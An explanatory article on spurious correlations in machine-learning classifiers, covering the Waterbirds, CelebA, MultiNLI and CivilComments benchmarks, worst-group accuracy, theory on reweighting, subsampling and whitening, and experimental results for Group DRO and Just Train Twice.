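# Applying research on spurious correlations to real-world datasets with limited compute

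## Spurious correlations, groups and worst-group accuracy

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a feature of the input and the label that holds in the training data but is not part of the task, so it can break once the model is in use. In the usual example, most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, so a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes) can label most of the pictures correctly from the ground alone. It will then mislabel a camel on grass. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) point out in *Out of Spuriousity* that the sand in the data does harm only when the model relies on it.

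The ground in these pictures is the spurious attribute. A core feature, such as the camel's hump, defines the label and stays valid when the data change. In their survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) define a spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the label, although it often predicts the label very well in the training data. The more useful part of their definition is that the same attribute value occurs with more than one label. For example, some camels stand on grass, and a rule based on grass will misclassify them. They trace such correlations mostly to how people collect data. Several rules may fit a small dataset equally well, some kinds of example may be heavily over-represented, and sampling noise can produce a pattern by chance.

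The same problem appears in the literature under other names, including shortcut learning, simplicity bias, group robustness and the Clever Hans effect (named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated cues). Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that researchers who use each name mostly cite their own community.

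### Groups and the two kinds of accuracy

Standard training goes by the name empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It looks for the model parameters θ that minimize the average loss over the n training examples:

(1/n) · Σ loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its label, and the loss grows as the prediction gets worse. Every example has the same weight, and the spurious attribute does not appear in the formula. If the attribute is easy to learn and gives the right answer for nearly all examples, relying on it lowers the average loss quickly. The few examples where it fails add little to that average.

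To see the failure, researchers split the data into groups of examples that share the same label and the same value of the spurious attribute. Two animals and two kinds of ground make four groups: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass, and camels on sand. A group label records which group an example belongs to. Groups with few training examples are called minority groups, and the correlation usually does not hold in them.

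Average accuracy is the mean of the group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the data. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy of any group. The worst group is normally a minority group, though *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) notes that this is not always true.

### The Waterbirds arithmetic

The best-known test case is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built for this purpose. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the spurious attribute is the background. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, give the training counts:

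| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

That makes 4,795 images. A model that uses only the background, predicting "landbird" for land and "waterbird" for water, is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of them, or 95.0%. The 240 it gets wrong are all the landbirds over water and all the waterbirds on land. Its accuracy on each of those groups is 0%, so its worst-group accuracy is also 0%. The 56 waterbirds on land are only 1.2% of the data, so a model could misclassify all of them and still have an average accuracy of 98.8%.

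Real networks do better than this simplified example. Sagawa and colleagues took a ResNet-50, a common image network pretrained on a large general image collection, and trained it with ERM until it fitted the training set perfectly, including the minority groups. Its accuracy on new images was 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group, so it had learned something about birds as well as backgrounds. On the study's two other datasets, average and worst-group accuracy were 94.8% and 41.1% for CelebA, and 82.5% and 65.7% for MultiNLI.

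In the Waterbirds test set, unlike the skewed training set, half the images of each kind of bird have land behind them and half have water. The background-only model would therefore get 50% of the test images right. Sagawa and colleagues therefore measure accuracy on each group separately and weight the results by the group's share of the *training* set, which brings the figure back to 95%. A reported "average accuracy" on Waterbirds normally means this weighted figure.

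### The four standard benchmarks

Many papers use Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (October 2026) still uses three of them. The sizes in the table below come from Hill and colleagues' group counts. The last column, calculated from the same counts, gives the best training-set accuracy that any rule could reach using only the spurious attribute, with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label in brackets.

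| Benchmark | Task | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Smallest group | Attribute alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 95.0% (76.8%) |
| CelebA | blond or not | gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 85.1% (85.1%) |
| MultiNLI | entailment, contradiction or neither | negation words | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation | 38.1% (33.4%) |
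| CivilComments | toxic or not | mention of an identity | 269,038 | 12,731 toxic comments, no identity | 88.7% (88.7%) |

The last column shows that Waterbirds is the only dataset where the attribute alone nearly solves the task. In CelebA, most women and most men are not blond, so the best guess from gender alone is always "not blond". Gender can only influence a prediction that also uses the rest of the image. The same is true of identity mentions in CivilComments.

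Sagawa and colleagues made the **Waterbirds** dataset by cutting birds out of photographs from a collection called CUB and pasting them onto photographs of ocean, lake, bamboo forest or broadleaf forest. In the training set, they put 95% of waterbirds on water backgrounds and 95% of landbirds on land backgrounds. Anyone with their scripts can change this percentage to make the correlation stronger or weaker.

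The Waterbirds dataset has two known defects. *MaskTune* (2022) reports that some background photographs already contained birds, so a "landbird" picture could also show a waterbird, and that some land species are labeled as waterbirds. The species list in *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) includes the Western Meadowlark, the Western Wood Pewee and the Eastern Towhee among its "seabirds". The tern is a seabird on the original list, and all three names contain the letters "tern", so a text search probably caused the error. A species table in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still puts all three under "water".

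It is not clear how much these two defects matter. After correcting both, *MaskTune* reports 80.8% worst-group accuracy for ERM, against the 60% that Sagawa and colleagues published. The difference of about 20 points is as large as the gains reported for many correction methods, but some of it probably comes from the training settings. The two figures come from separate training runs by different researchers, one on the corrected data and one on the original, and ERM results on Waterbirds vary with the settings (a wider search by Sagawa and colleagues gave 63.7%). Hill and colleagues knowingly use the wrong labels, which keeps their results comparable with earlier work.

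**CelebA** is a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no tags each. Its correlation between blond hair and gender occurs naturally, with 24% of the women and 2% of the men in the training set tagged as blond. The tags are its weak point. CelebA's creators disclose only that a professional labelling company supplied them. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently tag 1,000 of the images. The two disagreed about blond hair on 101 images and about "male" on 23. Wu and colleagues also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate face pictures, 112 of which have opposite blond tags.

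Errors like these hurt a small group far more than a large one. If just 1% of the roughly 67,000 non-blond men were wrongly tagged as blond, about half of the 1,387 "blond men" would not be blond. Wu and colleagues did not estimate this rate because they audited only the tags on which their annotators agreed at least 95% of the time, which excluded blond hair. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) manually checked 100 random CelebA images and found 15 mislabelled, but it counted an error in any tag, so the figure reveals little about hair. More relevantly, *SpurLens* (2025) found that in many cases where a modern image-and-text model disagreed with the hair tag, the true colour was ambiguous even to people. The test set also has only 180 blond men, so a measured worst-group accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 3 points from sample size alone.

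**MultiNLI** consists of sentence pairs, and the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Because of crowdworkers' writing habits, 76% of pairs whose second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing" are contradictions, compared with 30% of other pairs. Only 7% of the pairs contain such a word. Sagawa and colleagues reshuffled the public data into their own split, with half for training and unusually large validation and test sets, so that they could measure accuracy on the rare groups.

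The objection to MultiNLI is that its attribute, the presence of negation words, can affect the meaning of a sentence. Changing a photo's background leaves the bird the same, but removing "never" from "she has never been to Rome" reverses the meaning. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) makes this argument and calls negation words necessary features, meaning that the label cannot be determined without them, though they do not determine it alone. In its experiments, balancing the data did not make models insensitive to these words, and removing information about them from the model's internal representation significantly hurt performance. A method that trains a network to ignore backgrounds may therefore be unsuitable for negation.

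**CivilComments** holds online comments labeled for toxicity. The spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity, such as a race, gender or religion. This correlation also occurs naturally in the data, and it is mild. Of the comments that mention an identity, 16% are toxic, against 8% of the rest. Hill and colleagues warn that two versions are in use. One merges all the identities into a single yes-or-no attribute and has four groups. The other keeps them separate, following the benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020), whose eight identity groups overlap because one comment can mention several. Both versions use the same training, validation and test split, so it is easy to compare their results by mistake. "Minority" is also a loose term here, since Hill and colleagues apply it to the group of 90,337 non-toxic comments that mention an identity.

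Finding out whether a good score on these four predicts a good score elsewhere requires comparing many methods across many datasets.

### What a real project often lacks

Researchers working on a benchmark already know the spurious attribute, but with a new dataset they must first find out whether there is one, and people may not be able to see it. Le and colleagues give the example of frequency patterns in images, which networks rely on but humans do not see, so annotators cannot write group labels for them. Even when the attribute is visible, labelling takes hours, whereas every example in the four benchmarks already has a group label.

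A less obvious advantage of Waterbirds is its balanced validation set, which contains 133 waterbirds on land and 133 on water. Developers use the validation set for model selection, which means choosing hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and when to stop training. If Sagawa and colleagues had left it as skewed as the training set, about 13 of those 266 birds would be on land, and a single mistake would change the group's accuracy by nearly 8 points. For a model whose true accuracy on the group is 80%, the standard error would be 11 points instead of 3.5. Sagawa and colleagues say they balanced the set on purpose, could do so only because they were generating the images, and expect tuning on a skewed set to be harder and noisier. Delzer and Bender argue that validation sets with ample minority examples lead researchers to overestimate how robust the methods are in practice.

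Datasets also differ in size. Under the settings Hill and colleagues used, a full training run processes about 480,000 images on Waterbirds and about 3.3 million on CelebA, counting repeats. They ran all their experiments on two 24-gigabyte graphics cards. A project with a large dataset and one graphics card can't try dozens of settings and report the best, as researchers can with a dataset as small as Waterbirds.

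### Compute, annotation and held-out data

"Limited resources" can therefore mean a shortage of compute, annotation or held-out data. Compute is the processing time for all training runs, including those used only to choose settings. Annotation is the human work of finding the spurious attribute and writing group labels. Held-out data are labelled examples that the developer keeps out of training, either to choose between models or to refit part of one.

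A method can add little compute but need many group labels. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced Waterbirds to test, trains the network to minimize the loss of the group where it is currently highest. Its running time per pass over the data is within 5% of ordinary training, but it needs a group label for every training example, which for CelebA means 162,770 labels. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps an ERM-trained network fixed and refits only its final linear layer on held-out data with equal numbers from every group. The refit takes little compute and needs group labels only for the held-out set, but the rarest group limits that set's size. Hill and colleagues use half of the CelebA validation set. That half has about 91 blond men, so a balanced set made by discarding the surplus from other groups has about 364 images.

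Rare groups also take more work to annotate. To find 100 blond men by checking random CelebA images, an annotator would have to go through almost 12,000. If hair color is already labeled, the annotator only has to check about 1,750 blond images. Held-out examples of rare groups are also scarce. Setting aside a fifth of the Waterbirds training set removes about 11 of the 56 waterbirds on land from training, and 11 images are too few to measure accuracy on that group reliably.

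A method that trains without group labels can still need them for model selection. Just Train Twice trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong, so it needs no group labels for training. In the CelebA results that *MaskTune* collects, Just Train Twice reaches 81.1% worst-group accuracy when its settings are chosen using validation group labels. Without those labels it reaches 40.6%, which is lower than the 47.2% listed for plain ERM.

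## What theory predicts about cheap corrections

Corrections that take little compute change how much each training example counts, which examples stay in the training set, or how the last layer uses the network's features, without changing the network's design. Most of the theory about them concerns linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight, add the results to get a score, and predict the class from the score's sign. A network's last layer is a linear classifier on the features that the earlier layers compute, so the theory applies fairly directly to that layer but only approximately to the whole network.

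### Why training favors high-variance features

Most of the argument can be shown with a small example, simplified from one in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026). The training set has 1,000 examples, each with a label y of +1 or −1. The core feature equals the label. The spurious feature is +5 or −5, and its sign matches the label in 900 examples (the majority) and is opposite in 100 (the minority). Its scale is five times that of the core feature, so its variance is 25 times as large.

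Here, ERM starts with both weights at zero. The first step of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes each weight in proportion to the average product of its feature and the label. That average is 1 for the core feature and 5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 4 for the spurious one. Each feature adds its weight times its value to the score, so after this step the spurious feature contributes 4 × 5 = 20 for every 1 from the core feature.

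Longer training does not remove this advantage. The usual loss for two classes is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the label times the score. Once a classifier gets every training example right, doubling all its weights doubles the margins and lowers the loss again, so the weights grow forever and only their direction settles. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2017 that a linear classifier's direction approaches that of the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that still give every example a margin of at least 1:

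minimize ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example i

Holstege and colleagues rewrite ‖w‖² to show which features are cheap to use. They take the directions along which the features vary without correlation (the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix) and call the variance along direction k λₖ. They then divide the data's coordinate along each direction by √λₖ and multiply the classifier's coordinate by the same number. The scores stay the same. The classifier's new coordinate, vₖ, measures how much the score changes per standard deviation of movement along that direction, and

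‖w‖² = Σₖ vₖ²/λₖ

The same influence on the score therefore costs less along a direction with more variance. In the example, a margin of 1 from the core feature alone takes a weight of 1 and costs 1² = 1. A margin of 1 from the spurious feature takes a weight of 1/5 and costs 0.04, which is 25 times less. (The two features are correlated, so the directions differ slightly from the features themselves. Their variances are 25.6 and 0.35, and the first direction is almost purely the spurious feature.)

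Real training may stop far from the max-margin solution. Hill and colleagues found that retrained last layers had not reached it after ten times the usual number of steps. The preference for high variance remains even then, because an L2 penalty, a common regularizer that adds a multiple of ‖w‖² to the loss, introduces the same sum of vₖ²/λₖ.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) also proves a trade-off between reducing reliance on a spurious feature and reducing test loss, so using the feature can improve results when the test data resemble the training data.

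### How a large model memorizes the minority

With only these two features, a weight of 1/5 on the spurious feature would fail because it gives every minority example a margin of −1. The smallest-norm classifier that satisfies all the constraints uses the core feature alone. A large model can instead fit the 100 minority examples one by one.

Suppose each example also has thousands of noise features, random numbers unrelated to the label. The noise vectors of different examples are then nearly perpendicular, so adding weight along one example's noise vector changes that example's score and hardly any other. If each noise vector has a squared length of 400, as in the simulations of Holstege and colleagues, raising one example's margin by m this way adds m²/400 to the sum of squared weights. The classifier that fits all 1,000 examples with the smallest sum of squared weights gets 0.48 of each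 margin from the core feature. The spurious feature adds 0.41 when it agrees with the label and subtracts 0.41 when it doesn't, and the noise features supply the rest.

The noise weights don't help on new data. A new majority example gets a margin of about 0.48 + 0.41 = 0.89, while a new minority example gets about 0.48 − 0.41 = 0.07. The minority margin is small enough that a little noise can flip the prediction, even though the model fitted every minority example in training.

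*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) proves this for data with a noisy core feature. In the proof, a model that relies on the spurious feature has to memorize the minority examples, while one that relies on the core feature has to memorize every example whose core feature is misleading, which is a fixed share of the whole dataset. If the minority is small enough, relying on the spurious feature gives the lower norm. With enough noise features, the max-margin classifier's worst-group accuracy is then at most one third, whereas a reweighted classifier without noise features can exceed three quarters.

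The theorem's conditions are extreme. It requires at least 2,000 majority examples for each minority example, whereas Waterbirds has 19. The core feature must be so noisy that a classifier using it alone would misclassify at least 16% of examples, and the spurious feature must be almost noise-free. The theorem guarantees that some number of noise features is enough but doesn't specify that number.

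Experiments in the same study provide better evidence that this happens under ordinary conditions. In simulations with nine majority examples per minority example, the best small model reached 71.5% worst-group accuracy, while very large models reached about 45%. When the groups were equal in size, large models did better on the worst group too.

On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained networks of increasing width, reweighting the groups to count equally. Worst-group accuracy was 74.4% for the narrowest network and below 40% for those wide enough to fit the training data perfectly, although average accuracy rose with width. On Waterbirds, they fitted linear classifiers to random combinations of a pretrained network's features. Worst-group accuracy was 73.4% with 90 combinations and at best 57.6% once the classifier fitted all the training data.

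### When reweighting stops mattering

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight so that all groups count equally. On Waterbirds, a waterbird on land would count about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. Reweighting works well at the start of training. In the worked example, weighting the groups equally reduces the spurious feature's average agreement with the label to zero, so the first gradient step puts no weight on that feature.

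The effect fades once the model fits the training data. The max-margin problem contains no example weights, so its solution stays at 0.48 and 0.41 whatever weights the developer chooses. This happens because the loss is about e^(−m) for a large margin m, so multiplying it by 62 has the same effect as lowering the margin by 4.1, the natural logarithm of 62. That change is large when margins are around 5 but negligible when they are around 500.

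Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found this fading in real networks. They trained image classifiers on 5,000 cats and 5,000 dogs with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network labeled as dogs. After 1,000 passes over the data (epochs), that number had no clear relation to the weights. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, reports the same fading. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) give a formal account of it in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

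Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that Group DRO has the same problem, even though it changes its example weights during training. Their simplest case is a linear model with squared loss and more features than examples. Each gradient step adds multiples of the training inputs to the model's parameters. Example weights alter the multiples, but the total change always stays within the space that the inputs span. If no input is a linear combination of the others, exactly one change in that space makes the model fit all the labels. ERM, fixed reweighting and Group DRO therefore end at the same model if they start from the same parameters and reach zero training error.

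Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide, fully connected networks with squared loss. Without regularization, their result for logistic loss covers only linear models. They also assume a small learning rate, unlimited training time and a weight above zero for every example in the long run. The usual methods for avoiding the result each violate one of these conditions.

Early stopping ends training while the weights still have an effect. Developers often do this without meaning to. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT, the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, but people normally train BERT for three or four. Many real training runs therefore never approach the limit the proof describes. The drawback of early stopping is that the stopping point becomes another setting to tune.

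Regularization works if it is strong enough to keep the model from fitting the training data. Zhai and colleagues show that if a regularized model with squared loss still reaches a training loss below ε, its predictions differ from those of plain ERM by an amount on the order of √ε, so a weak penalty makes little difference. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored some of the effect of the weights, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. They object that the strength of the correction then depends on a penalty with no obvious link to it. Batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal values, also preserved some of the effect in their residual networks, but they could not establish why. The ResNet-50 in most Waterbirds and CelebA experiments uses batch normalization, which is another reason not to treat the theorem as a prediction for those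 benchmarks.

Subsampling discards examples until all groups are equally large. This gives each discarded example a weight of zero, which removes its constraint from the max-margin problem. When the worked example is cut to 100 majority and 100 minority examples, the max-margin solution's weight on the core feature falls from 0.48 to 0.33, and its weight on the spurious feature falls from 0.41 to zero, because using the spurious feature no longer reduces how much the model has to memorize.

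On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues subsampled the training data to 3.4% of its original size and got 84.9% worst-group accuracy from a large network. Their best reweighted network, trained on all the data, got 74.4%. Average accuracy was about 89% for both. Subsampling also shortens training, so it is worth trying early when compute is limited.

A second argument for subsampling doesn't depend on memorization. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that subsampling beats ERM when the data have tails, as in a normal distribution, and makes no difference when they don't, as in a uniform distribution. The max-margin boundary depends on the most extreme examples, and a larger group has more extreme ones. In a given direction, the farthest of 3,498 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.6 standard deviations from the center, compared with about 2.3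 for the farthest of 56 draws. A boundary halfway between the extremes of two such groups would be about 0.6 standard deviations too close to the smaller group.

Reweighting can also keep working simply because the model is too small to fit the data. That is common when a developer refits only the last layer, as Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025) point out in *Thumb on the Scale*. They study two classes of unequal size and show that the usual weight, the ratio of the class sizes, is then too low. With π₊ as the minority class's share of the data, π₋ as the majority's, and δ as the number of features divided by the number of examples, the weight that equalizes the two error rates is

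π₋/π₊ + (π₋/π₊ − 1) · δ/(2π₊ − δ)

When the minority share is 20% and there are five examples per feature, the usual weight is 4, but the formula gives 7. Weighting also beats subsampling in this setting, because discarding examples raises δ.

The formula holds only if δ is below 2π₊, which means the minority class needs more than half as many examples as there are features. The last layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so the minority would need over 1,024 examples, far more than most rare groups have. The derivation assumes squared loss and features that vary equally in all directions. Real features vary mostly along a few directions, so the real requirement is probably lower, and Stromberg and colleagues use a smaller "effective" dimension for real images.

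### Whitening the features

All the corrections so far need labels for the groups or classes they balance. Holstege and colleagues instead use whitening, so that high-variance directions no longer need a smaller norm for the same margin. Whitening centers the features, rotates them onto the uncorrelated directions and divides each coordinate by √λₖ. Every direction then has a variance of 1, and the norm becomes Σₖ vₖ². In the worked example, a margin of 1 now requires the same norm through either feature, and a classifier that uses the spurious one still has to memorize the minority.

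Standardization, the more common preprocessing step, rescales each feature separately. It doesn't remove the correlations between features, so variance can still be concentrated along directions that combine many of them.

Their theorem covers data like the worked example, with noise of variance σ² added to the core feature and equally strong noise, relative to its scale γ, added to the spurious one. The labels are balanced, and the numbers of examples and noise features grow together, with more noise features than examples. With ρ for the correlation between label and attribute (0.8 in the example), the max-margin weights on whitened data approach

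core: (1 + σ² − ρ²) / ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²)

spurious: ρσ² / (γ · ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²))

The scale γ cancels when the spurious weight multiplies its feature, so enlarging that feature no longer increases its influence. For σ = 0.1, the value used in the simulations, the core feature contributes 0.97 to the score and the spurious feature contributes 0.02.

The result is less reassuring when the features are noisy. For σ = 1, the same formulas give limits of 0.40 and 0.24. These equal the weights from an ordinary least-squares regression of the label on the two features, which uses any feature that adds information about the label. Whitening removes the advantage a feature gets from its scale, but an informative spurious feature still receives weight. The theorem also assumes that the spurious feature is at least as noisy as the core feature, which excludes the case that Sagawa and colleagues analyzed.

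Whitening can work poorly when the number of features is close to the number of examples. Some estimated variances are then almost zero, and dividing by their square roots inflates useless directions so much that the classifier can use them to memorize the training examples. Plain whitening performed poorly in simulations with equal numbers of noise features and examples. Holstege and colleagues therefore use a standard shrinkage estimator, which adjusts each estimated variance before the division.

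They tested the method by fitting a new linear classifier to the final features of fine-tuned networks, using a ResNet-50 for Waterbirds and CelebA and BERT for MultiNLI. They used no group labels, even for model selection, and chose the L2 penalty by validation accuracy averaged over the classes. On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over untouched features and by 23.6 points over standardized ones, so standardization lowered it by about 10 points. Whitening also brought a significant gain on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI.

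The Waterbirds result is stronger than it looks because the test used a validation set as skewed as the training set, with only 13 waterbirds on land, instead of the usual balanced one. However, the training set had 12 more waterbirds and 12 fewer landbirds than usual, so the absolute scores may not be strictly comparable with those in other papers.

Whitening adds less to methods that already correct the last layer. Combining it with DFR raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but not significantly on CelebA or MultiNLI. Combining it with NeuronTune, which removes features with unusually high values on misclassified examples, lowered the MultiNLI result by 0.8 points.

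To see why whitening barely changed worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, Holstege and colleagues measured the average variance of the directions that each classifier used. Whitening lowered this variance on all three datasets, as intended. This did not help on MultiNLI, probably because negation words do not correspond to the high-variance directions in BERT's features. Negation words may also be necessary for the task, as the previous section explained.

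Whitening equalizes the scale of features whether they are core or spurious. If the core feature in the worked example had the larger scale, max-margin training would rely on it more, and whitening would remove that advantage. The method therefore relies on the assumption that the features with the most variance are the spurious ones. For a ResNet-50, the calculation takes far less computing than one pass of the Waterbirds images through the network, but checking whether whitening helped still requires some examples with known groups.

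### Groups missing from the list

Group DRO and DFR need a list of groups, which may be incomplete in a real project. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analyze this case in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*. They assume that the population has at least two groups, that ERM finds the model with the lowest average loss, and that Group DRO finds a model with the lowest worst-group loss over the listed groups. They prove that there is then at least one group whose omission from the list has one of two consequences. Either the ERM model is already optimal for the shortened list, so Group DRO need not improve on it, or some optimal Group DRO model has a higher loss on the omitted group than the ERM model does.

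The proof starts from the fact that ERM has the lowest possible average loss. Any model whose group losses differ from ERM's must do worse than ERM on at least one group, since otherwise its average would be lower. If Group DRO with the full list of groups gives such a model, the group to omit is one on which that model does worse than ERM. Once that group is off the list, nothing else in the objective keeps its loss low. A separate argument covers the case where the full list gives the ERM model.

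The table shows how this can happen in a made-up choice between two models. It gives each model's error rate in three groups, with each group's share of the data in brackets.

| | Group A (80%) | Group B (10%) | Group C (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM model | 5% | 30% | 10% | 8% |
| Alternative model | 10% | 15% | 40% | 13.5% |

With all three groups listed, Group DRO selects the ERM model because its worst group error is 30%, compared with 40% for the alternative. If the developer does not know about group C, the worst listed error is 30% for the ERM model and 15% for the alternative. Group DRO then selects the alternative, which raises the error on group C from 10% to 40%. If the list omits only A or only B, Group DRO still selects the ERM model.

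The proposition shows only that a group with this property exists. It doesn't show how to find that group, how large the damage is or how likely it is that a developer forgot that particular group. It doesn't guarantee harm either, since the first of the two consequences is enough to satisfy it. Group DRO lowered accuracy on the unlisted group by 6 to 40 points compared with ERM in synthetic data that Gourabathina and colleagues designed to produce the problem, where the listed and unlisted groups had opposite spurious correlations. In practice, this means only that a better score on the listed groups is not evidence about the others.

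### What theory cannot show about a given dataset

Developers can check some of the conditions in these theorems on their own data by counting features and examples, computing the variance along each direction, and testing whether the model fits the training set perfectly. For example, if a reweighted model's training accuracy is close to 100% and still rising, they have good reason to try subsampling or a stronger penalty.

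The conditions that decide whether a correction helps are harder to check. The covariance matrix does not show whether a high-variance direction represents the background or the bird. It also does not show how noisy the core feature is compared with the spurious one, which determines how much memorization each strategy needs. Measuring that noise requires examples labeled for both features.

*Avoiding Spurious Correlations*, which compares theoretical failure modes with results on image datasets, finds that the group labels in standard benchmarks do not fully capture the spurious correlations in them. Even with complete group labels, then, a theorem about four groups may describe only part of what a network learned from Waterbirds. The theorems also leave out model selection, since they compare models trained at fixed settings.

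## Benchmark experiments that retrain the whole network

Real training often stops well before the limit in the reweighting theorems, so we need experiments to find out how well a correction works. The experiments below update every weight of the network, usually a ResNet-50 for images or BERT for text, and cover Group DRO, balancing and Just Train Twice (JTT).

### Group DRO

With n_g for the number of training examples in group g, the objective of Group DRO is

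min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) · Σ loss(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ), summing over the examples i in group g

A simple algorithm would always train on the group with the highest current loss, but Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier method of this kind unstable in some settings. They instead give each group a weight q_g and let the weights change gradually. Each step draws an example from some group g and updates that group's weight:

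q_g ← q_g · exp(η · loss)

The algorithm then rescales all the weights to sum to 1 and takes a gradient step on the example's loss multiplied by q_g. At the default η of 0.01, if one group's loss stays 1 higher than another's, the ratio of its weight to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7 after 100 updates to each group's weight, and by about 150 after 500.

Group DRO loses its effect once a network fits the training data perfectly, so Sagawa and colleagues compared standard training with two stronger forms of regularization. These were early stopping and an L2 penalty 10,000 times the default on Waterbirds and 1,000 times the default on CelebA. The table gives worst-group test accuracy for ERM first, then for Group DRO.

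| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0%, 76.9% | 41.1%, 41.1% | 65.7%, 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3%, 84.6% | 37.8%, 86.7% | no benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7%, 86.0% | 25.0%, 88.3% | 66.0%, 77.7% |

Group DRO needs the regularization, but on the two image datasets the same regularization harms ERM. The regularized network can't fit all the training data, and ERM fits the smallest groups worst. Under the strong penalty, ERM's accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was 35.7% even on the training images. The last two rows therefore overstate Group DRO's advantage over a well-tuned ERM model.

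Even with regularization, accuracy drops more from training to test for small groups than for large ones. In the strongly penalized Waterbirds model, it dropped 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group. The best value on Waterbirds, C = 2, adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training has to reduce the smaller group's loss further. This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. However, C is another setting to tune, and at C = 4 the small groups improved while the large ones got worse.

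### Class and group balancing

Balancing is simpler, and developers can apply it to classes or groups. Subsampling, also called subsetting, happens once, before training. Reweighting is also called upweighting. Upsampling keeps all the data but draws from each class or group with equal probability, so it draws examples from the rare ones repeatedly. On average, this has the same effect as upweighting.

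Subsetting by group discards most of the data, leaving only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds images. Upsampling instead repeats images from the smallest groups many times. In one pass over CelebA with equal draws from the four groups, each image of a blond man is drawn about 29 times, while more than half of the images of non-blond women are never drawn.

Sagawa and colleagues compared group upsampling with Group DRO, tuning the penalty and the stopping point for both. Upsampling raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 63.7% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 47.8% to 83.3% on CelebA. Group DRO reached 91.4% and 88.9%, so upsampling achieved almost nine tenths of Group DRO's gain over ERM on both datasets. But on MultiNLI, upsampling scored 64.8%, slightly below ERM's 66.4%, while Group DRO scored 77.7%.

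If the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the parameters, fixed weights can in principle do as well as Group DRO, because some set of weights has the Group DRO solution as a minimizer. Neural networks don't meet this condition, and Sagawa and colleagues construct a two-example case in which Group DRO gets a worst loss of 0.6 while every choice of fixed weights gives 1.0. Even in the convex case, finding the right weights means solving the Group DRO problem first, and weighting by inverse group size is only a rule of thumb.

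### Just Train Twice

Group DRO and group balancing need a group label for every training example. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use the mistakes of a first model as a substitute. They train this model with ERM for a limited number of epochs, T, and collect the training examples it gets wrong in an error set E. They then train a second model from the start, counting each example in E λ times:

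minimize λ · Σ loss over examples in E + Σ loss over all other examples

The idea is that a briefly trained model learns the spurious correlation first and so gets the minority examples wrong. The best settings were T = 60 and λ = 100 for Waterbirds, T = 1 and λ = 50 for CelebA, and T = 2 and λ = 6 for both text datasets.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
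| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| JTT | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |
| Share of the gap closed by JTT | 75% | 81% | 48% | 95% |

The last row averages 75%, which is the paper's headline result. The Group DRO figures for the first three datasets come from Sagawa and colleagues and include the group adjustment.

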